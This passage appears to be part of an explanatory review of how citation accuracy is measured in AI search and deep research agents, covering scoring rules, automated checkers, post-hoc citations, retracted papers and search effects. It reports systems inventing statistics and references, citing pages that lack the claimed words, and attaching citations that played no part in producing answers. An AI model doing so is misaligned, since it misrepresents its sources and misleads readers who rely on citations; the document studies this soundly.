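| It cost £2 million and carried 9,000 vehicles a day in its first year. | B, C | The cost in B, the traffic figure in C |
| Engineers strengthened it in 1988. | D | A history of the bridge, with nothing about 1988 |
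| It is now the busiest bridge in the county. | None | – |

Three of the four sources (A, B and C) support all or part of the sentence that cites them, so citation precision is 75%. The sources fully support only the first two of the four sentences, so citation recall is 50%.

Small changes to the scoring rules can change the scores a lot. If each source had to support its whole sentence alone, B and C would fail and precision would drop to 25%. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, gives a recall score of zero to any sentence that needs a citation and has none. Excluding the fourth sentence from the calculation instead would raise recall to 67%. Some studies compare each sentence with every source cited anywhere in the answer. Under that rule, recall would rise to 75% if page C also mentioned that the bridge is the county's busiest, although a reader would not know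 to look there.

None of these scores measures truth. A sentence can match its source perfectly when the source is wrong.

The measures became common in 2023. Nelson Liu and colleagues audited the first search engines that wrote their own answers. According to *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the audit found that the engines often cited inaccurately. The same year, Tianyu Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark whose method of scoring recall is now standard.

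### Reports from deep research agents

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions, some on debated issues and some from specialists, to nine public search and research products, with results as of August 2025. For each statement in an answer, they recorded which sources the answer cited and had a language model judge which sources supported the statement. Citation precision is the share of citations whose source was judged to support the statement.

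| Product | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Some of these figures look doubtful. GPT-5 deep research scored exactly 87.5% on three other measures and 12.5% on this one. All four are multiples of one eighth, which would be unlikely across 303 long answers, so they may come from a very small sample or a mistake in the table. The paper's text also gives Gemini's precision as 40.3%.

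Perplexity's two results are hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate. But if 97.5% of its relevant statements had no supporting source, only about one answer in six would contain a relevant statement with any support. Most of the accurate citations must then belong to statements the judge classed as irrelevant to the question. The precision column is probably more reliable.

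Other tests of similar products gave higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses 100 tasks from real Perplexity users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests use different questions and scoring rules, so these numbers don't show whether the products improved.

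A low score also does not show what went wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through three open-source research systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Each system divides the work among several agents, which may all run on the same language model. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A claim can be rewritten several times before it reaches the reader, and its citation can get lost in any of those rewrites.

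| System | Citation recall | Errors in which the claim was absent from the material the model had been given |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

Most of the errors in MS-Agent's reports were citation errors. The claim came from material the system had read, but the citation was missing, incomplete or misplaced. Some citations pointed to the system's own notes instead of a source. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, repeatedly invented statistics and cited real pages that did not contain them. A reader who follows the citation finds no support in either case, but only TrajectoryKit's claims were mostly made up.

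Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator excerpts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. Over 50 tasks, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall is less certain, since each recall figure has a standard error of about four points.

### How models check support

Almost all of these results depend on an automated checker, which splits an answer into claims, fetches the text of each source and asks a language model whether the text supports the claim. The verdict depends heavily on the model's instructions. *Dr.Credit* (2026) tells the model to divide each claim into separate facts and look for direct support for each. If the claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, a page with only the launch date leaves half of it unsupported. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) also accepts reasonable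 inferences, so a report of efficacy above 90% supports the claim that a vaccine was "highly effective".

Automated checkers agree with people fairly well, though far from perfectly. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had three doctors judge 284 pairs of medical statements and sources. GPT-4 matched the majority view on 88% of them. The doctors matched one another only 85% of the time on average, so some disagreement comes from the question itself. In *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between the checker's labels and human labels on 100 tasks was only 0.62. Hirsch and colleagues' method, which had to choose among six labels, matched human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

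Errors of this size distort the results, especially for good systems. Suppose that sources support 90% of a system's claims, and that a checker is right 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. Out of 100 claims, it will accept about 79 of the 90 supported ones and about 1 of the 10 unsupported ones, giving a measured support rate of 80%. If the true rate were 20%, the measured rate would be 27%.

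Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether the source exists, which only requires comparing a few fields of the reference with a record. To check support, a verifier has to find the relevant passage, work out exactly what the citing sentence claims, and decide whether the passage implies that claim. It can easily be misled by a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

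Verma tested this on US court opinions and legal briefs by taking real citations and either substituting an unrelated case or changing only the page number within the same case. These changes isolated the question of support, whereas the error rates that Magesh and colleagues found for legal research tools combine wrong answers with misused sources. Fourteen model configurations then read the paragraph and the text it now cited, and judged whether the citation was sound.

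The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, an opinion cited page 364 for the quotation "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page to 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed words to page 371 that are not there. Among the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted for a verbatim quotation, 92% did not contain the quoted words. An ordinary text search could have caught most of those.

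Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. The table shows results for court opinions with the basic prompt and then the strict one. The last column assumes that 10% of citations point to the wrong page.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% → 77.5% | 34.9% → 49.3% | 16% → 15% |
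| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% | 34% → 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% | 36% → 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 50% → 53% |

Verma concludes that the strict prompt makes models more likely to flag any citation, without making them better at telling good citations from bad ones. That is true of most of the models, but Opus 4.6 caught many more wrong pages with it and raised hardly any extra false flags. The true detection rates may be a little higher than the table shows, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the claim too. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

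### Citations added after the answer

Even a source that supports a claim may have played no part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* if the source also helped cause the model to make it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers Berlin and cites a page that says so. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model used that page to produce the answer. If the model generated the answer from its training and then looked for a page that matched, the citation is unfaithful, though it looks the same to the reader.

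Some systems are designed to add citations only after the text is written. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, GPT-4 wrote paragraphs about what groups of genes do, and a separate program then searched for publications to support them. The program found at least one acceptable reference for 720 of the 721 paragraphs in which it could identify something to search for. Of the 50 cited abstracts that the researchers read, 40 contained evidence for the text. Most of these citations were correct, but none could be faithful, because GPT-4 had finished writing before the search began. A search for supporting papers may also miss papers that contradict the text.

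Wallat and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Command R+, a model built to answer from documents and cite them. The model first writes an answer without citations, then a version with them. The researchers took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted each one, without its context, into a different document, and asked the question again. If the model made the same statement, they checked whether it now cited the altered document.

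It did so in 12% of cases when the altered document was a random one, 57% when the model had identified the document as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else. The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but the percentage is the share of planted documents that the model cited, which is weak evidence about its ordinary citations. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The document that originally supported the statement was apparently still available, so the model could have taken the answer from there and added the altered document because the words matched. The results are good evidence that Command R+ matches words when it assigns citations.

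Models also use sources without citing them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found claims that matched search results the answer never cited. Claims that matched no search result, and so probably came from memory, were often inaccurate. Models vary widely in how much they rely on memory, even when they can search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

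Correctness may be enough for someone who reads every source. Faithfulness matters more when the material is too long or technical to check, as in law and medicine, because the reader then takes the citation as a sign that the answer came from that source.

### Retracted papers and empty records

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, which discusses health information, considers whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose, as well as whether it exists and supports the claim. A retracted paper can exist and contain the exact claim, yet still be a poor basis for a medical decision.

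Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of those answers (their article gives both numbers). Grok 3 relied on a retracted paper 69 times by one count and 53 by another, and mentioned the retraction 32 times. The retraction notices were easy to find, since the researchers had collected the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction".

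These counts do not show how often chatbots rely on retracted work in general, because each question described one retracted paper. Naming that paper was the right answer, and the only mistake in doing so was failing to warn the user that it had been retracted. DeepSeek-V3 used a retracted paper only once, mainly because it seldom found the right paper. It invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

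Another problem is that indexes such as Google Scholar contain entries for works that nobody can locate. A search tool that finds such an entry gets a title and authors but no text, so it cannot check whether the work supports the claim. Some scoring rules would still accept the reference. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for scientific research agents, has its judge count a reference with only a title as supporting if the title suggests that the paper is relevant. Invented titles usually seem relevant because the model wrote them to suit the subject. A nonexistent work could therefore pass checks of both existence and support, though how often this happens is unknown.

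### Whether search moves the fault

Testing the claim about relocation requires measuring both faults in the same model, with and without search. Wu and colleagues came close to this in early 2024. They had GPT-4 write 1,200 medical questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, the physicians' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum, then asked several models those questions, including GPT-4 with and without web search. Their checker compared every statement in an answer with every source the answer listed. The middle two rows below combine two of their published rates.

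| | GPT-4 without search | GPT-4 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Links that do not work | 31% | 1% |
| Working links that support nothing in the answer | 30% | 4% |
| Working links that support at least one statement | 39% | 95% |
| Statements that no listed source supports | 58% | 31% |

With search, dead links almost disappeared, far fewer of the working links were useless, and unsupported statements fell by nearly half. Most of the remaining faults were unsupported statements, even though these had also become less common.

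Many of the remaining failures probably came from answers without citations. GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. If those answers were of average length, they would account for about two thirds of the unsupported statements, and sources would support about 87% of the statements in the other answers. GPT-4 with search also did better on the Mayo Clinic questions, where about 80% of answers had support for every statement, than on the more open-ended Reddit questions, where around 30% did.

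The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the version with search was a different product with a modified prompt. It also covers only one model, which is now old.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured both faults in newer models, all of which could search. Among the eleven commercial models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in the sentence only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. In these models, working links to relevant pages that lacked the claimed facts were far more common than broken links.

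The size of the gap is less certain. The parser applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, which may include some the citation was not meant to support. The test also judged each source separately, so a sentence that needs two sources together could fail against each one. The relevance judge read only the first 5,000 characters of a page, and if the fact judge did too, it would have missed any support further down. The paper reports 130 questions, but the models' success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible with 30 questions and not with 130.

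The study's other experiment comes closest to testing whether searching itself causes misuse. Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links worked at every setting. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload. The agents may also have written more detailed claims after more research, which would be harder to support. Some samples seem small, since Claude's percentages at ten calls could come from as few as 39 citations.

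The evidence that more searching increases misuse therefore comes from two models that could already search. Misuse became less common with search in GPT-4, the only model discussed here that was tested both with and without it.
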